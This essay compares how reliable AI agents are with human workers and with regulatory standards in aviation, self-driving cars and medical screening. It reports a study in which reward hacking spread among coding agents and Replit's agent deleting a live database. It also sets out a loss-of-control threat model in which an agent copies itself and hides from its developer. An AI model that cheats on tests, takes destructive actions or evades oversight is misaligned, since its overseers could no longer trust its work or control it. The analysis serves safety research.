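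The second check helped, but much less than an independent one would have. If the two nurses' oversights had been unrelated, pairs would have detected about 89%. Although the procedure required the nurses to check separately, the results imply a dependence between their oversights of about 0.49 by Swain and Guttmann's formula, almost exactly the level they call "high".

Part of the reason seems to be *social loafing*, or making less effort because someone else is also responsible. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses improved from 63% alone to 83% in pairs. Pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

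Some simulations have found larger benefits. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single nurses with pairs caring for a simulated patient. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single nurses caught a dosing error 9% of the time and pairs 33%. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two nurses checking independently would have caught only 17% of the dosing errors and 79% of the wrong vials. The pairs may have done better because they talked to each other, although chance could also explain some of the difference.

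What the checker is told to look for also matters. ECRI describes a 2010 simulation in which second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did.

Checks in ordinary hospitals have been more disappointing. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) covers 5,140 doses observed in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks had no clear effect on the number of errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, perhaps because they did so when they had a specific doubt.

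*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before hearing what the first nurse found. In Barker's 1962 study, if a second nurse had checked doses against the medication cards, an error on a card would have misled both nurses.

An earlier review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. None of the studies measured whether it reduced harm.

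The evidence for having doctors discuss each other's patients is better. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports that regular cross-checking reduced adverse events by 40% in a trial with 1,680 patients in six departments. Most of the reduction was in near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, so patients may have benefited less than the 40% figure suggests.

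### Where to put the checks

Checks take time, so a long task can't have one after every action. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how far apart they can be. If each unit of work is right with probability p, and every stretch between checks should be free of errors with probability τ, then the longest stretch is:

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

An agent that gets each unit of work right 95% of the time could do 13 units between checks and still have at least a 50% chance of having made no errors. If it got each unit right 99% of the time, it could do 68.

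In one example, an agent does 100 units of work, and each check repairs a faulty result 99% of the time. The chance that at least one check fails to repair an error is up to 3.8% with a check every 13 units, compared with 1% with a single check at the end. The earlier checks look harmful here because the calculation assumes that the last check can repair a result with five errors as easily as a result with one.

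That assumption fails when later work builds on an early error, or when an action can't be undone. Li and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database when nobody was supposed to change anything. Even a perfect review the next morning would have come too late to prevent the deletion. They recommend a check before every serious irreversible action, however reliable the agent has been.

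### A million steps without an error

An agent can get a second opinion without a colleague, because a developer can run the same model again. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

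For each move, the system gave several runs of a small OpenAI model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. The runs proposed moves until one move was three votes ahead of every other. If each run is right with probability p, and all wrong runs propose the same wrong move, then the right move wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

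The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would have made about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. When an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the formula predicts one wrong decision in about a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting works here because each step is a single move, so separate runs can easily agree. Two runs that each planned 1,000 moves would agree only if every move matched. The researchers calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each vote. Many professional tasks also have more than one good answer. Two programmers asked to design a database would produce different designs, and counting identical answers would not show which was better.

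For voting to work, the right answer also has to be more common than any wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its success rate to 23%.

Even in this puzzle, some errors were related. More moves than expected had two wrong votes in a row, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by throwing away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

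The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could make one. If the strategy had been wrong, the runs would probably have followed it and produced matching answers. Voting is therefore a very good way to repair slips, but it may do little for mistakes, which people and agents find harder to notice.

### When models make the same errors

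Different models often make the same errors, which limits how much it helps to use different models for the votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

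The 33% is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose the tempting ones too. A few of the shared "errors" may be right answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. Still, a checker that gives the same wrong answer can't catch the error, whatever the reason they agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models loses in this way. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

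k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

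Kohli estimated that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes. That estimate is rougher, and it probably favours people, because an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better or worse.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A vote among their answers could therefore have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems. With only 17 such problems, the true share that all the models would fail could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

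Choosing a checker from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

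Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading their judgements, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly.

The formula suggests that making a checker more accurate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the other model's. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

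A check can avoid relying on shared beliefs by bringing in new information. Li and colleagues give the example of a made-up reference in a scientific paper. It can look exactly like a real one, so a person or model won't catch it by rereading the paper, however carefully, but can by searching for the cited work. Similarly, a coding agent learns more from running its program than from asking a second model whether the program looks right.

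### Cheating that spreads between agents

People in a team can pick up each other's bad habits as well as catch each other's errors, and so can agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

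In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work still showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 59 then cheated themselves, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected.

Warnings worked better. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates cheated too. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a single warning.

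These results don't mean every team of agents will cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task included a test that honest work could not pass. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

One agent's violation can raise the error rate in the endurance formula for the whole team, including the agents that are supposed to check the work. The voting system for the Towers of Hanoi avoided this because no run had access to the others' votes. But most teamwork requires agents to read one another's work, so developers can't keep them entirely separate.

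### From endurance to loss of control

The same arithmetic applies to *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. An agent might have to work for weeks to bring this about. It might need to access other computers, copy itself onto them, earn money to pay for them, and hide all of this from its developer.

People get a few percent of items wrong and still run companies and build power stations, because they repair most of the errors that matter. An agent that repaired its errors well enough would not need near-perfect accuracy at each step either, so we can't count on errors to stop agents from carrying out such a long plan.

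Suppose the plan takes 500 hours of work and an agent makes five errors an hour. If it leaves 10% of its errors unrepaired, and each of those has a 5% chance of making the plan fail, it would succeed about once in 270,000 attempts. If it left only 1% unrepaired, it would succeed 29% of the time at the same error rate. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not sustain a dangerous project.

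One objection is that people finish long projects with help from colleagues, while a rogue agent would have no such help and its developer would be trying to catch it. A slip that is harmless in an ordinary job, such as leaving a file in the wrong folder, could expose the agent's whole plan. If 50% of unrepaired errors ended the task, rather than 5%, the agent that left only 1% of its errors unrepaired would be back to one success in 270,000 attempts.

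This is a strong reason to keep monitoring agents closely, but it depends on how good the monitoring is. Embezzlers have kept frauds going for years despite regular audits. An agent could also try many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. In practice, copies of one model would tend to fail in the same ways, and the first failure could alert the developer to the rest.

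Another objection is that agents are still poor at recovering from planning errors, which they would need to do to carry out a long plan. In the desktop experiments by Hu and colleagues, none of the 48 recoveries without a hint involved a planning error. To hide from a developer for weeks, an agent would have to notice when its plan was failing, often without clear feedback. Running more copies would not help if they all accepted the same bad plan. This weakness makes the human comparison less worrying for present agents, but developers are trying to fix it because ordinary customers also want agents that can recover from a bad plan.

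The argument also doesn't establish whether an agent would want to escape control. An agent might be able to work for months and still do only what its users ask. Endurance makes some harmful projects possible, but how likely an agent is to attempt one is a separate question. Even with no plan to escape, an agent with broad access could do serious damage if it pursued a misunderstood instruction for days and nobody checked.

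In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, the risk could rise as agents become able to work on longer projects, unless safeguards and training improve.

If METR's 50% horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 500 in about 15 months. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so an agent can often test its work as it goes, while an agent trying to evade its developer could not safely test whether the developer would notice.

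## What standards do machines have to meet when they replace people?

An agent that can work for days without failing may still be too dangerous to leave alone, so somebody has to set a standard for accepting it. Regulators have set standards for other machines in very different ways. Aviation authorities limit how often an aircraft's systems may fail. The British government plans to compare self-driving cars with good human drivers. The US Food and Drug Administration has let software diagnose an eye disease without a doctor, even though the software misses about one case in eight.

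### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft systems now do much of the work that pilots and flight engineers once did by hand. Rule 25.1309, nearly identical in the US and Europe, requires any catastrophic failure of these systems to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. It allows less serious failures to happen more often.

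| Type of failure | Possible effect | Highest rate allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress or minor injuries, and much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. At the time, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of them. The regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

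1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says that the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The standard began as a comparison with the past. It sounds extreme mainly because it applies to one failure condition at a time.

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing alone. A system that just met the limit would run for 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 11 years, but a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

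*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

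Manufacturers therefore must rely mostly on design and analysis. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so critical systems have backups. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if one in 1,000 failures of the first part also disables the second, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times as often as allowed. Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure, such as placing two systems so close together that damage to one could affect the other.

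Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish this degree of independence between two programs, even if separate teams write them. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how developers specify, write and check the software.

The rule also limits failures that nobody has noticed, because a backup is little use if it has already failed. If an accident requires two failures and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show under the European version that the combined probability of such hidden failures is no more than one in 1,000.

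The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also warns that a calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Pilots don't have to meet any such figure. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify their errors in these assessments, although manufacturers may assume that a crew will handle a failure correctly if this takes no exceptional skill. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds if a faulty reading from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Two crews could not regain control, and 346 people died in 2018 and 2019. The 2024 guidance follows a law that Congress passed after the crashes, and emphasises that manufacturers should document how quickly pilots need to respond.

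### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This requirement is not yet in force.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, also considered requiring self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

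The Act would allow a standard above that of careful and competent drivers. In June 2026, the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed that machines should only have to match them. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms. It added that a higher standard would differ from a draft United Nations regulation and could delay cars that would save lives.

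The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small trials would not produce enough data to show whether a car had met the target, and collision statistics arrive only after the cars are on the road. The department instead proposed ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking care around cyclists. Another is that the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

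Such principles are practical because assessors can observe how a car behaves before the public uses it. But the department assumes that a car that drives carefully in tests will also crash less often. The Act requires the government to report on the cars' actual performance every year, which will eventually test this assumption.

There are no British results yet. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that about two dozen cars were being tested in London in October, all with a safety driver. One had stopped in the middle of a single-lane street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way.

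### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

The best evidence comes from the United States, where the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
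|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over this distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three, including any that were another driver's fault. The reduction in injury crashes has been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of the company's first 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction.

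The human figures come from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because injury crashes are more than three times as common per mile in its San Francisco benchmark as in its Phoenix one. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records because people don't report every crash to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

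Mismatched units could distort the comparison even more. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts its own cars the second way, so it has to count human drivers that way too. Nationally, police reports show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

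Waymo acknowledges that its cars' injury rate is lower partly because they sometimes drive empty, for example between passengers. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that triggered them were 95% rarer than in the human benchmark, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

A stronger objection is that Waymo compares itself with all drivers, including the drunk and distracted. That comparison shows whether robotaxis are safer than today's drivers overall, but not whether they meet the British standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive that way. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, a difference partly addressed by a study of insurance claims that Waymo took part in. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models.

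Since Waymo runs a taxi service, one could also compare it with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC did this for New York and claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than the city's for-hire fleet. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo says no public data allow a reliable comparison with taxi drivers.

Independent researchers have found similar reductions in injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

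It is less certain whether Waymo also prevents deaths. Americans have slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would have had only about three over the whole distance Waymo has driven. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful result.

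In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Zipper agrees the data show about a tenfold reduction in serious injuries, and that occasional strange behaviour by the cars doesn't outweigh this. The Argument has the better case on injuries, but Zipper's doubt is much more reasonable for deaths, and for companies that have driven fewer miles or published less. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that companies' methods differ so much that their safety claims can't be judged by a common standard.

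Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is safe enough before making this comparison. It bases the decision on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash data then help show whether the argument was right. The cars can also get remote advice from a person in confusing situations, so the crash record reflects a system that still has some human help.

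### Should slightly safer cars wait?

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled how many lives would be saved by introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves varied how soon the cars would reach each level of safety, how quickly people would adopt them and how much the cars would keep improving. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

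Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would do a fifth of the driving. Cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 800 deaths a year, and cars that were 90% safer would prevent 7,200. If the 90% safer cars were ten years away, using the 10% safer ones in the meantime would save 8,000 lives.

This assumes that early use doesn't delay the better cars. Early use could bring them sooner, because companies learn from driving on real roads. But a terrible crash could turn the public against the technology and delay them. In the example, each year of delay would lead to 6,400 more deaths, so a 15-month delay would cancel the whole benefit. Kalra and Groves compared deaths under different policies and did not model such a backlash.

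There is also a moral objection, presented in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that a drug company whose trial killed patients could not excuse itself by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with an experimental car. Early self-driving cars may also kill different people from the ones they save. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

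Waymo's cars already have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the question of whether being 10% safer is enough no longer matters much for Waymo. It still matters for companies whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers, or whose safety nobody has measured well.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Surveys suggest that most people want much more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging self-driving vehicles and others human-driven ones. To be equally tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to find the risk of self-driving vehicles broadly acceptable, it had to be about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

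Waymo is about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark by its injury figures, so it would meet the lower of these two standards. It is about 20 times as safe for serious injuries, but that is still well below the higher standard.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated the reasons for such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. One reason was *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person. Another was that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver would see a car that is 40% safer than average as a step down.

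People therefore do hold machines to a higher standard than humans, but the gap is smaller than it appears. It is reasonable for people to want a self-driving car to be at least as safe as they are, and this demand becomes extreme partly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues found these attitudes hard to change.

More recent British research found more moderate views. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A DG Cities survey found that raising the standard further could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents.

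People may also accept less safety in practice than they ask for in surveys. A survey respondent can ask for a car that is 100 times safer without giving anything up, while someone who needs a ride home has to weigh safety against price and waiting time. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, but this doesn't show that everyone accepts the risk, because other people on the road, unlike the passengers, didn't choose to take it.

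### Diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in 12 months.

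Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 patients with diabetes at ten clinics. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and to clear at least 82.5% of the others. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The researchers compared its results with the judgement of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images, rather than with that of the patients' own doctors.

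The software therefore misses about one patient in eight who has the disease. That rate would be far too high for an aircraft's controls, but the disease usually develops slowly, so the next year's test can often catch a missed case. If misses were independent from year to year, the software would miss a patient with the disease twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next. Many people with diabetes also skip their recommended eye examinations, so for them the alternative to the software is often no examination.

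### What general-purpose agents lack

All of these standards are for machines with a well-defined job. IDx-DR examines one kind of photograph for one disease, and a self-driving car must stay within the areas and conditions it was designed for. But a user can ask a general-purpose agent to book a flight and then to rewrite a company's payroll software. Testing the agent on the first job reveals little about how well it would do the second, and nobody can list in advance every job a user might request.

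Regulators can also count these machines' opportunities to fail in flight hours or miles, which are imperfect units, but everyone can measure them the same way. An agent's work has no such unit, because its actions range from reading a file to deleting a database. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats comparisons that include a count of opportunities as much stronger evidence than raw incident counts. Without that count, researchers can compare only the proportions of different kinds of failure, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* did for driverless cars and human drivers, and can't tell who fails more often.

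The comparison with drivers also depends on decades of police reports. Most offices keep no similar record of employees' errors. Even in hospitals, where an error can kill, staff may report only a tiny fraction of errors, as Barker's 1962 study found. A company that wanted its agent to match a careful and competent accountant would usually have to measure its accountants' error rates first.

Agents' errors are also hard to rank by severity. Police forces and aviation authorities use agreed scales that run from minor injury to multiple deaths, but no accepted scale ranks harms such as leaking a secret, corrupting a backup or insulting a customer. The effects may also take months to appear, whereas a car crash is usually obvious at once.

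Finally, agents change quickly. Aircraft manufacturers must reassess safety whenever they modify a certified design. Waymo combines crash data from many versions of its software, but those versions all do the same job. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, customers may also give the new one different tools and harder work, so the old model's record becomes much less useful.

An employer can recover some of these advantages by giving an agent a single job. Suppose an agent only pays invoices, and the company knows its clerks pay one in 1,000 wrongly. If the agent paid 3,000 typical invoices without a mistake, the company could be about 95% confident it was at least as accurate as the clerks. An agent with a tenth of the clerks' error rate would pass this test about three times in four. But the test could easily miss a much rarer and more serious failure, such as sending the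 company's entire balance to a fraudster once in 100,000 invoices.

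## Should an unsupervised AI agent be held to a higher standard than a person?

Some legal scholars think an AI agent should only have to match a person. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators require an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. According to InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law*, Professor Ryan Abbott wants the law to hold self-driving cars and human drivers to the same standard.

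Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for much more in *New Paper*. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a problem. Skilled people working alone usually get 1% to 10% of nontrivial items wrong, so even 99.9% accuracy would mean making at most a tenth as many errors.

### When the alternative is a fallible person

Most kinds of work have no agreed measure of good performance, but an accountant can judge whether another accountant acted sensibly. Reed and colleagues think professionals could judge an agent's work in the same way. They add that the public already accepts the standard applied to people, and that employers accept the risk that an employee will go rogue.

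A stricter standard for agents can also lead to more errors, by keeping them out of work they would do more accurately than people. Suppose a company pays 100,000 invoices a year and its clerks get one in 1,000 wrong, or 100 a year. An agent that gets one in 1,500 wrong would make about 67 wrong payments. If the company insists on an agent ten times as accurate as its clerks, it will make about 33 more wrong payments a year than it would with the current agent, until a better one exists that meets the standard.

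The company could also let the agent prepare the payments and have a clerk approve them. If the clerk caught half of the agent's errors, about 33 wrong payments would remain. Agents can therefore still do the work under a strict rule for unsupervised operation, so waiting to let them run unsupervised does less harm than it does with self-driving cars. But at a minute per invoice, approval would take almost 1,700 hours a year, or 50 hours for each wrong payment prevented, which would be a waste for small bills.

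A company might accept an agent that is less accurate than its clerks. If the agent gets two invoices in 1,000 wrong, clerks get one wrong, and each error costs $100 to fix, the extra errors cost 10 cents per invoice. An agent that saves $2 per invoice would easily be worth it. This reasoning is fair only if the company pays for the errors, because a supplier who goes unpaid gets no share of the savings.

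Philosophers have debated a similar argument about transparency. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues argued that it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI systems that are already at least as transparent as human decision makers. Hill rejects this in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Applied to errors, the argument would assume that the human standard is high enough, which there is some reason to doubt. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous Vehicles* points out that people want to drive, and that very strict tests of eyesight and skill would rule out too many of them. Human standards are therefore partly a compromise with human limits, and society need not extend the same leniency to a machine.

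The same Oxford page gives a reason to distrust demands for near-perfect machines. The people a safety measure harms can be identified, but those it protects are known only as statistics. A supplier whom the agent fails to pay will complain, but nobody knows which suppliers the clerks would have failed to pay. This difference may explain why an agent's errors attract more attention than the errors it prevents, but it doesn't make the agent's errors worse.

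### Ten times the work

Agents work fast, and a company can run many at once. If an agent has the same error rate as the clerks but handles a million invoices a year instead of 100,000, it will make 1,000 wrong payments instead of 100.

An agent that pays ten times as many invoices as a person, at the same error rate, will make about ten times as many mistakes, but it will also pay about ten times as many invoices correctly. Similarly, a bus company that runs ten times as many buses can expect about ten times as many accidents, yet nobody requires its drivers to be ten times as careful. If the extra work is as useful as the original work, the harm per unit of benefit stays the same, so volume alone is no reason for a higher standard.

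The total matters more when people can correct only a limited number of errors. Suppose the company's staff can correct 300 wrong payments a year. They could correct all 100 of the clerks' errors, but if the agent made 1,000, they would leave 700 uncorrected. For staff to correct all its errors, the agent could get no more than three invoices in 10,000 wrong, which is less than a third of the clerks' error rate.

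The total also matters when the extra work is worth less than the original work. A sales agent that sends ten times as many emails may annoy ten times as many people, but it will probably not win customers at the same rate.

If a manager checks the accounts every evening, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person with the same error rate can make ten times as many errors before anyone notices. The manager could check more often instead of requiring a lower error rate.

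### A hundred copies of one worker

Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day, and their errors are independent. A company then replaces them with 100 copies of one agent, each with the same 1% chance. In the extreme case, whatever makes one copy fail makes them all fail.

| | 100 independent workers | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors a day | 1 | 1 |
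| Variance of that number | 0.99 | 99 |
| Chance of at least one error in a day | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more errors in a day | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

For n workers who each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the variance is:

n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Real copies fall between the two columns because they work on different tasks. If their failures had a correlation of 0.39, the figure Kohli found for the errors of different models, the variance would be about 39. The correlation could rise suddenly when something changes for all the copies at once, such as the format of a supplier's invoices.

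Whether errors shared by all copies of an agent are worse than independent errors depends on how the damage adds up. A bank that can fix five errors a day but not 100 should prefer the independent workers. If a single error shuts down a factory, the copies are much safer, because they would shut it down on 1% of days instead of 63%. Copies are also easier to correct, since a developer who finds the flaw can fix it in all of them.

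Lowering the error rate is an inefficient way to deal with shared failures. To bring the variance for the copies down to 0.99, the company would need an agent with a daily failure chance of about one in 10,000, a hundredth of the human rate. Even then, any failure would affect all 100 copies at once. Limiting how much the copies can do in total before someone checks the results would reduce the damage directly.

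Buying agents from several companies may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. It recommends that regulators test whole populations of models as well as each model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly discusses whether a fleet of agents can exceed the risk an institution is willing to take, even when each agent looks acceptable.

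Reed and colleagues overstate the contrast with human behaviour when they say it is correlated only when people intend it to be. Depositors who rush to withdraw their money from a failing bank act alike without having planned it together. People share faults too, so the case for a higher standard depends on agents sharing more faults than people do.

### People rarely work alone

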